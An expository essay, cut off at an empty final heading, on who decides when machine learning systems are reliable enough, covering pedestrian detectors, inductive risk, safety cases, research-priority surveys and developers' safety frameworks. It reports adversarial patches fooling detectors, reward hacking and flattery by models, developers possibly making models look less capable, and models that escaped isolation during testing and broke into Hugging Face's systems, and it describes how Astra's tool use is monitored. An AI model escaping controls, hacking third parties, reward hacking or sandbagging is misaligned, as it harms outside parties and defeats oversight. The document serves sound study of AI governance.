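# Who decides when machine learning systems are reliable enough to trust, and by what criteria

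## What has to be decided before a learned system is trusted

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Companies build such systems into cars, aircraft, hospital equipment and general-purpose assistants, although they know of unsolved problems with reliability. Reliability means how dependably a system does its job in actual use. No complex learned system gets everything right, so waiting for a faultless one would mean never using one. Somebody has to decide which problems engineers must solve before a system is used, how much risk from the remaining problems is acceptable, and whether a given system stays within that limit. People who work on the subject disagree about who should decide and by what criteria.

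A pedestrian detector in a car, for example, takes pictures from a camera behind the windscreen, draws a box around everything it classes as a person, and gives each box a confidence score. If a box lies in the car's path, other software applies the brakes. The detector can miss a person, or it can report one who is not there and make the car brake hard, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

### Why ordinary checking falls short

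Engineers check conventional software against a specification, a document that sets out what the program must do in every situation that matters. The design breaks these requirements into parts, and tests check each part against the specification. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, engineers at the car-parts maker DENSO, tried to apply this process to learned models. They found that such models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

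Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so developers collect road scenes, label the people in them, and train a model until the boxes it draws around people match the labels. They usually hold back part of the collection as test data. A good score on the test data shows that the model can handle more pictures of the same kind. But nobody knows how the collection relates to the roads the car will meet, as Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae pointed out in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018). Those roads also keep changing after the tests are over.

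As a remedy, they propose specifying the test data. In their example, 40% of the scenes come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The detector must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day but 85% at night, when the specification gives more weight to vehicles. They made the figures up, but anyone who filled in such a table for a real car would be deciding, before running any tests, which errors matter most in which conditions.

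Training also leaves no design to inspect. If the detector misses people in wheelchairs, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can add pictures of wheelchairs and train again, and the new version may then behave differently on scenes that have nothing to do with wheelchairs. (Practitioners call this "change anything, change everything".)

A detector that draws a box around a person doesn't show which parts of the picture produced the box. Some tools highlight the pixels a detector seems to rely on, and Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, tested two of them on one fixed detector and two sets of driving scenes. The usual test is to delete the highlighted pixels and measure how far the detector's response falls. For the better of the two tools, the result correlated strongly with the detector's response before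 the deletion (0.70 to 0.82). Even among detections of similar strength, that tool's explanations were mostly less faithful on one set of scenes than on the other. The explanations therefore need to be checked under the same changes of scene as the detector.

*Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) tested leading pedestrian detectors on datasets other than the ones they were designed for, and found that detectors with impressive benchmark scores did poorly after even small changes in the data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five general object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness with no further training. Performance fell by up to 62.9% at night. The least robust detector kept about 69% of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions. A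 carmaker would probably see smaller losses, since any sensible carmaker would also train on night scenes. The bad-weather pictures also came from a different dataset, so some of the loss may not have been due to the weather. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a system that works in one set of conditions will work in another.

Noise too faint for a person to see can also make an image model give a wrong answer with high confidence, and so can a patch designed to mislead it and placed in the scene. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested such patches on ordinary detectors and on vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together. On the original scenes, the patches defeated one vision-language model, InternVL3-2B, in 57.7% of cases, nearly always by making it miss the object. On road scenes from the robotaxi company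 Waymo, for which the patches had not been tuned, the failure rate fell to 35.4%, and missed objects accounted for only 4.6 percentage points of that. In the other failures, the model put the object in the wrong place or gave it the wrong label, and the software that uses its output cannot detect such errors. The ordinary detectors showed much less of this change. Whether the lower failure rate is an improvement depends on what the rest of the car can do about each kind of failure, which a single score does not show.

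### Three decisions

Suppose a carmaker has a detector that works well by day but less well at night, can be fooled by a patch, and occasionally mistakes a traffic cone for a child. People who ask whether it is "reliable enough" are usually asking three questions at once.

They may be asking which weakness to work on first. The carmaker's head of engineering could decide that, or a research council that funds work on night vision. They may be asking how much risk is acceptable in a car that goes on sale. The answer is a risk acceptance criterion, a rule set beforehand, such as a numerical limit or the principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". A transport ministry could set it, or the people who walk along the roads where the car will be driven. Or they may be asking whether this detector, in this car, meets the criterion, which seems like a question for the carmaker's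 safety team or an outside test laboratory.

The same people can make all three decisions. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did so for SMIRK, an open-source emergency-braking system that uses a learned pedestrian detector and runs only in a simulator. They chose to concentrate on a mechanism for rejecting unfamiliar input, set the limits, and concluded that their evidence was sufficient. The limits included 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and no more than 7% missed within 50 metres. They took the 93% from a worked example in the guidance they were following, and adapted the limits in general from an earlier pedestrian-detection project. This is reasonable for a demonstration that its makers say must never go into a real vehicle. If the system were in a car on sale, pedestrians might ask why the limit is 7% and not 2%, and precedent would be a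 weak justification.

Evidence informs all three decisions but settles none of them. Mahin and colleagues found that bus detection was the most sensitive to conditions. That finding alone can't tell engineers whether to work on detecting buses before pedestrians, because failing to detect a bus causes different harm from failing to detect a child, and one problem may be far easier to solve than the other. Tests are even less able to determine how much risk is acceptable. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but the easier one to control, since the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing when the car brakes for something that isn't there. Deciding how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other means weighing harm to pedestrians against harm to people in cars.

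Even after someone has fixed the limit, judging whether the detector meets it takes more than measuring and comparing. There are two arguments for this, both much older than today's learned systems.

### How sure is sure enough

No amount of testing makes it certain that a detector meets its limit, so whoever declares that it does has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that the strength of evidence required depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. We want far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than before accepting a batch of belt buckles. Since accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, he concluded that scientists make value judgements as scientists and not merely as private citizens. He wondered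 how probable the Manhattan Project's scientists had required it to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form.

A small calculation shows the effect. Take the hypothesis that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and let p be its probability on the evidence. Using a detector that meets the limit brings a gain G, using one that does not brings a loss L, and leaving it on the shelf brings neither. On the ordinary rule of maximising expected value, the detector is worth using when

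p × G > (1 − p) × L, that is, when p > L / (G + L).

If the car only counts the people on each pavement for the city's planners, and the loss from a bad detector is four times the gain from a good one, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If the detector controls the brakes and the loss is 99 times the gain, the threshold is 99/100, or 99%. Tests that make the hypothesis 95% probable are therefore enough to trust the detector for counting but not for braking. The ratios of 4 and 99 do not come from the test results. A larger G, the gain people forgo when a good detector goes unused, lowers the threshold.

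The main objection came three years later, in Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that if the right threshold depends on the use, and a hypothesis can have many uses, then scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The probability that it is clean might be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a child. A scientist who declared the vaccine clean or not clean would serve either the vet or the physician badly. Reporting the probability would let each of them decide based on what is at stake. Likewise, test engineers would report 95% and leave the city planners and the people responsible for the brakes to draw different conclusions.

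Rudner had anticipated this, and answered that reporting a probability of 95% already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 95%. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and that it looks nothing like science as we know it, since physics books print Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached.

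A more damaging reply is that people make judgements about error long before anyone reports a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed this using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of dosed rats in 1978, and other pathologists later read the same liver slides twice more. At the middle dose, the three readings found tumours in 20, 27 and 9 of 50 rats. The paper industry had requested the last reading, in which seven pathologists resorted to majority voting. Calling doubtful growths malignant rather than harmless raises the apparent danger. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because other liver damage visible on the slides gave away the higher doses.

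Detector tests involve many such choices. Florez-Zela left out pedestrians less than 30 pixels tall, and counted a person as found only if the detector's box and the true one overlapped by half or more. These conventions do no harm in a study of explanations, but a carmaker that adopted the first would report a miss rate that excluded the most distant pedestrians. When Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, the formula they used to pick the best of their trained models contained essential trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it.

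Philosophers still argue about how much of Rudner's conclusion survives. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about the original argument and rebuilds it for scientists who advise policy makers. Speakers in a talk at the AAP 2026 philosophy conference in July added that scientists also help to frame which options and outcomes policy makers consider, so reporting probabilities does not achieve the division of labour Jeffrey wanted. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, holds that nobody has refuted Jeffrey. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks some arguments that learning algorithms are value-laden are hasty, but agrees that building them in practice involves value judgements.

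Both sides seem partly right about the detector. Test engineers do better to report a probability than a verdict, since other people know the stakes. But they leave the whole decision to those people only if they also disclose the choices behind the number (which pedestrians counted, what counted as a miss) in enough detail for someone else to choose differently and recount.

### Questions that testing cannot reach

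Rudner's argument requires evidence that yields a usable probability, and such evidence is not always available. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His first example in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) was radiation. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly dose of about 150 millirems. If harm rises in proportion to dose, that dose would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, and confirming this by direct experiment would take about eight billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. Another example was catastrophic reactor accidents. Engineers can combine component failure rates to estimate roughly one accident in ten million years of operation, but they cannot prove that they have thought of every way a reactor can fail. Checking the estimate by experience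 would mean running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

Weinberg called a question trans-scientific if answering it would be too expensive, if its subject was too variable for firm prediction, such as the behaviour of a particular person, or if it concerned values, such as which scientific problems deserve priority. The detector raises all three kinds of question. Staging every rare combination of weather, clothing and movement often enough to count the failures would be too expensive. Nobody can predict what a particular child at the kerb will do. Whether to improve night vision before reducing ghost braking is a question of value.

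A letter in *Minerva*, titled *Science and Trans-Science* like the Weinberg essay it answered in the same journal, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for learned systems because better simulators or mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour may make some questions answerable. Engineers can also make a question they cannot answer matter less. Weinberg himself wrote that the dispute over permissible radiation eased when reactor builders learned to cut emissions to a hundredth of the original standard or less.

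Weinberg wanted scientists to settle the scientific part of a dispute among themselves, and the rest to be dealt with through formal hearings or politics. He thought scientists had a special duty to say where science ends, but noticed that experts are often reluctant to do so.

### The safety case

Several industries deal with this mixture of measurement and judgement by means of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the detector, a very short one might run like this:

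1. The claim is that the car is safe enough on rural roads because the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
2. The argument is that the test scenes represent those roads, that none of them played any part in training, that a 7% miss rate is tolerable when the driver can still brake, and that a separate check rejects unfamiliar pictures.
3. The evidence consists of the test results, the records of how the team collected its scenes, and the analysis of what drivers can do when the detector fails.

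*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to approve the system. They all assume the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise. Real cases are far longer than the one above. SMIRK's has 34 separate items for one function in a simulator, and it excludes deliberate attacks, so a misleading patch would not count against it.

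Reviewers can challenge a written argument, but somebody still has to choose the limit on risk. Buhl and colleagues write about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. In their illustrative sketch, risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a thousand people reaches one in ten million. Weinberg thought nobody could directly check a probability of about that size for reactors, so showing that a model is within the limit would depend mostly on the argument and very little on accident counts. Critics say safety cases give false assurance because a sound one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

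There are five main views on who should decide: that researchers should set the priorities, that developers should judge their own systems, that a public authority should approve a system before anyone uses it, that developers should decide under outside checks, and that the people exposed to the risk should set the limit. A person can consistently hold more than one of these views because they do not all concern the same decision.

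## The view that researchers should set the priorities

The people who study how machine learning systems fail seem an obvious choice to decide which failures to work on first. They could make that decision while a transport ministry still set the acceptable level of risk for a car and an outside laboratory still tested it.

The case for researchers rests on their technical knowledge. A driver whose car brakes hard on an empty road knows that something is wrong but not why. The detector may have mistaken a shadow for a leg, the lens may be dirty, or someone may have mislabelled a batch of training pictures, and each cause calls for different work. Researchers also find weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. They have designed patches that fool detectors and measured how often the patches work, so carmakers can develop a defence before a criminal tries one on a real road. Research takes years,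 so a programme that starts only when accident reports come in will deliver results late.

Researchers have sometimes identified real problems early. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing its job. Its example was an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision. Ten years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) described a version of this in language models, which can learn to flatter people at the expense of the truth when they are trained to win approval. Another of the five problems was how a system behaves when the world differs from its training data, as when a detector trained on daytime data is used at night.

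The DENSO engineers drew up their list in 2018 and 2019 by comparing learned models with what an ordinary engineering process requires. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) grouped the open problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims people intend) and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system. Robustness is still unsolved. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

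Lists like these help doctoral students find a topic, but a research council that can fund only one project in ten needs to know which problems should take priority.

### One list for the whole field

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an attempt to list priorities that researchers everywhere could accept. A committee of eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, wrote the first draft. They started from the International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments back, and added material from existing agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. They sent the draft to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, from American and Chinese universities, frontier developers, government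 institutes and civil society. The final text came out on 8 May, after several rounds of comments.

It divides technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It deals mainly with general-purpose AI, but the division would fit the pedestrian detector too. Assessment would include measuring how many people the detector misses at night, development would include building one that misses fewer, and control would include spotting failures on the road in time to intervene.

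Researchers from rival companies and rival countries worked on one text, which suggests that they see much the same open problems. It is weaker evidence that they agree on priorities. The drafters tried to include the topics that academics, companies and civil society suggested, and a list can grow to satisfy everyone without anybody compromising. The three-way division gives a funder no basis for deciding whether better audits matter more than better monitoring.

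The drafters single out "areas of mutual interest", where rivals would gain by sharing results. Their first example is carefully defined risk thresholds, and they compare these areas to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This is helpful advice about where cooperation will be easiest, but the danger may be greatest in other areas.

### Who could solve each problem

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on frontier models at each stage of ordinary risk management, from planning to mitigation, and identified 39 open problems. They do not rank the problems either, but unlike the earlier lists, theirs gives the type of nearly every problem and who is best placed to deal with it.

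Some problems persist because the science is unsettled. One example is machine unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a dangerous ability. Current techniques suppress the ability in most situations, but a determined user can bring it back, and nobody has agreed on a way to make the loss permanent.

Other problems arise because frontier models do not fit established risk management. Safety standards rank measures built into the product above protective guards, and guards above warnings to the user. For a language model, the closest equivalent to a built-in measure is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The evidence so far suggests that filtering can prevent a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but not simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Engineers therefore can't assume that the highest-ranked measure will work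 best.

In the remaining cases, people broadly agree on what to do but do it badly or not at all. For example, several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but only a small fraction of the reports lead to any visible response.

Of the listed problems, 18 are labelled as poor fit with risk management, 12 as poor implementation and 8 as unsettled science, and one has no label. Researchers have the strongest claim to set priorities for the eight on unsettled science. A better theory won't get incident reports answered, and a company's management or a regulator could do more about that than a laboratory. The counts are only a rough guide, because Ziosi and colleagues call their list illustrative and warn that an area with few listed problems may be too poorly understood for anyone to describe its problems.

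The paper lists frontier developers among the responsible parties for 37 of the 39 problems, and regulators for only 13. The two exceptions are how to stop companies gaming the categories regulators use to sort AI systems, and how to make outside assessors truly independent. Developers might gain from weak answers to both. The paper's contributors list no frontier developer among their institutions, so outsiders drew up the agenda and gave developers this large role.

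Several groups also share responsibility for many of the problems. For example, collecting and linking data on what models do after release falls to developers, the businesses that deploy their models, risk experts from other industries, intergovernmental organisations, non-profit researchers and affected people. Because none of these six groups has the lead, each can reasonably wait for the others to act.

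### Asking experts for a ranking

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to produce the missing order of priority. They divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with those who were first author on papers chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area. Respondents chose the fields they knew and rated about five areas each, so each area had between two and three raters on average.

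For each area, respondents gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- **Importance:** resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding, spent on the area within two years, "would lead to significant, measurable advancements".

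O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a score that they call promise:

promise = average importance × average tractability

The highest possible score is 25. The table gives the top five areas, followed by two that respondents thought important but hard to advance with $10 million. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
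|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
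| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

Forecasting ranks first, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. A fourth rating of 3 would have lowered the average to 4.50 and the score to 19.13, tying forecasting with cyber testing for fourth place. Agent monitoring has nine ratings on each scale, so a single answer could not change its score nearly as much. Detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has yet measured received the most ratings, 16 on each scale, and ranked sixth.

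O'Brien and colleagues tell readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. They excluded 29 areas for having too few ratings, and their list of the 15 most promising areas includes two with average tractability of 3.86 and 3.50, below their stated minimum of 4.

The order depends just as much on the question's budget of $10 million over two years. If the question had offered $100 million over five years, and respondents had given access control a hypothetical 4.50 for tractability, its score would have been 4.75 × 4.50 = 21.38, enough for first place if the other scores stayed the same. A change in that direction is plausible. O'Brien and colleagues expect the important but less tractable areas to need larger programmes lasting several years, and they suggest that governments fund them.

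The wording also favours people who build tests, because the question was about "measurable advancements" within two years, and tests produce measurements. Six of the top ten areas involve testing for dangerous capabilities, while the theory of why training works came near the bottom. That ranking may still be sound judgement.

The definition of severe harm has a similar effect. A detector that overlooks people in wheelchairs kills them one at a time, so a respondent will count 100 deaths only if they think to add up the accidents. The scale also doesn't measure how much a solution would reduce the risk. A respondent who strongly agrees that two solutions would each reduce it "significantly" gives both a 5, even if one would prevent ten times as many deaths as the other.

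Respondents were also rating their own fields. All but one of the 53 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. This is a weak signal for funders, although O'Brien and colleagues call it a strong one. People who have spent years on a problem usually think it is important and believe that more money would help. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much respondents favoured their own specialities. Of the 43 who gave details about themselves, about half were academics and only one worked mainly for a government.

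A funder with $10 million and two years could still reasonably use the ranking to draw up a shortlist, and then ask more people about the areas with only three or four ratings.

### How far experts agree

Expert rankings are useful only if experts can tell promising research from unpromising research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they can, although its main aim was to test the judgement of AI models.

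One study used a model to write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments in answer to 45 questions, then recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing a researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

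Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence, which happened in 65 of 353 comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time. A more usual method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

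The 77% figure therefore describes the clearest cases. For an ordinary choice between two reasonable proposals, 53% is more relevant, and a funder who asks one expert will often get a different answer than another expert would give. Funders would do better to ask several experts, let them discuss the proposals, and give more weight to those who say they are sure.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these problems. In 23% the two disagreed about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in another 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More evidence could settle the factual disagreements, but there may be no fact that settles how much novelty should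 count against importance. Weinberg put the choice of which scientific problems deserve priority among the questions of value that science cannot answer, and how to weigh these criteria looks like such a question. O'Brien and colleagues decided the weighting for their respondents by multiplying two averages and leaving novelty out.

*TASTE* probably understates what experts can do. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and some of the proposals lay outside their specialities. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers did not have enough resources to form a considered opinion. Choosing between two similar experiments may also be harder than choosing between whole fields. Even where the researchers agreed, they may have been wrong, since nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones succeeded.

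Letting AI models choose would not help at present. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. One reason is that models gave a proposal too much credit for answering the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

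*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar shortfall on a much larger scale. AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers that the same communities published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers were taking than at turning them into concrete approaches. However, because the study uses whatever a community publishes as the standard of good taste, it cannot show whether the community was working on the right things.

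### Who steers research in practice

Researchers choose their topics within limits set by their employers, funders and data providers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined the resulting research. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

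Company research increasingly concentrates on testing models and training them to behave as intended before release. Company interest in bias has waned, and most of the influential work on it now comes from universities. Company papers are also cited far more often. After Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for jointly written papers, companies had 1,527 papers with about 120,000 citations, while universities had 3,578 papers with about 79,000. Academics who build on the best-known work will often start from a question that a company chose.

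Strauss and colleagues then searched the titles and abstracts for high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, factual errors and copyright. Only 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of all the universities' dealt with any of these topics. The companies published about eight papers on misinformation and nine on medical settings in more than five years. Neither group published any on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

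There are several reasons not to lean too hard on these percentages:

- A keyword search misses papers that use other words.
- The search covered only published research and left out system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. A company that studies its users' conversations and quietly fixes what it finds leaves no trace in the count.
- The data stop in March 2025, and they say almost nothing about cars or aircraft, since they cover only generative AI.
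- Nobody knows what the right share would be.

The companies also devoted a larger share of their research to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% compared with 12%), so critics can't fairly say that the companies ignore these topics.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic risks from future models. A company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product may lose customers and give material to people suing it. This explanation is plausible, but the counts do not prove it. Universities have no chatbot to protect and still reach only 6%. Strauss and colleagues would attribute that to a lack of data, since companies hold the records of what deployed systems do, and outsiders cannot study harm in use without them.

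The experts' ranking is also rather similar to the companies' output, since tests that developers can run before release dominate both. This may be because the companies are working on the right things. But the survey is not an independent check on their priorities, because O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of areas and most of their invitees from the existing literature, which the companies have done much to shape. The researchers' judgements in *TASTE* are not an independent check either, since its questions derive largely from 93 proposals presented in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

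Foundations and governments can pay for research that companies would not choose, though the published sums are modest. O'Brien and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had paid out $25 million in grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. In a separate call for proposals that closed in April 2025, it planned to spend $40 million across 21 research areas, or about $1.9 million per area. That is less than a fifth of the $10 million in the survey's question. Giving $10 million to each of the 105 areas would cost just over $1 billion. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among its partners. Funders also set priorities when they choose which research areas to list in a call for proposals.

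Researchers at the companies can fairly reply that they see how people use a model, which failures users report, what data went into its training and how it did in internal tests. Outsiders see little of this. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, when hardly anyone else can study them. If the people who know most about how systems fail should set the priorities, many of the people setting them for frontier models would be developers' own employees.

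The reply is right about knowledge, but it doesn't account for the employer's influence. An engineer who finds that a chatbot makes some users dependent on it may not be free to publish the finding or spend the next year studying it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may also want its model to appear less capable than it is, to meet regulatory standards, which gives it less reason to invest in detecting hidden abilities. They add that some companies, including Anthropic, have nonetheless worked on the problem.

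Strauss and colleagues propose that developers give outsiders privacy-protected records of how their deployed systems behave. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would want legal protection before agreeing, because the records could be used against them in court. With these records, outside researchers could compare a company's priorities with the failures its users encounter, which only the company can do now.

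## The view that developers should judge their own systems

Developers' knowledge of their own systems also supports the larger claim that they should decide when those systems are safe enough to use. An outside examiner would have to ask the developer for the model, the test records and help from its engineers, and might need months to learn what those engineers already know.

Developers can also act faster than a government ministry, which would have to find out what a company was running before ordering it to stop. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at OpenAI, several models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running on research computers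 wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

Defenders of this view add that developers face consequences for their mistakes, because victims can sue and customers who lose trust in a product can buy a rival's. Delays hurt a developer as well as failures, so it has reason to take both seriously.

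OpenAI holds a qualified version of this view. It promises to build industry standards "with or without government support", but in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) it also asks governments to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. For now, developers make most of the decisions about their frontier models, under rules they wrote themselves.

### How a threshold works

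Those rules are in its safety framework, a written policy on how it tests its models and when it will release, restrict or hold them back. Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, obliges the developer to add safeguards or stop. Nobody can count the harm a model does before anyone uses it, but testers can find out what it is able to do. (People dispute how well ability predicts harm.)

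Testers have to try hard to bring out a model's abilities, because poor testing can make a model score below a threshold it could reach. Anthropic (2026) lists some lapses from the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the framework's public change log. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model answer several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much ability.

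The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of danger. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Astra was the first model to reach Critical. For hacking, this threshold means that a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided from preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached this level. OpenAI ran more tests and announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached it.

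OpenAI added safeguards before it had the final result. From 7 August it monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the short piece of text a model produces at each step) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

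The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards are needed. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Under the framework, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In August it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure computers, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls.

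Whether this counts as halting development depends on how the promise is interpreted, and OpenAI is the one interpreting it. OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports the view that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in may already have reached it. By Fortune's account, a model qualifies if it can design and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI evidently disagreed that those models qualified, since it later called Astra the first model at that level. Both positions are defensible, because people can disagree about what counts as "entirely new" and "well-defended".

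Anthropic's framework relies less on a single threshold that triggers a fixed response. Since February 2026 the company has published Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models together, and Roadmaps, which set safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still includes both. Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version extended safety case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

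### From training to release

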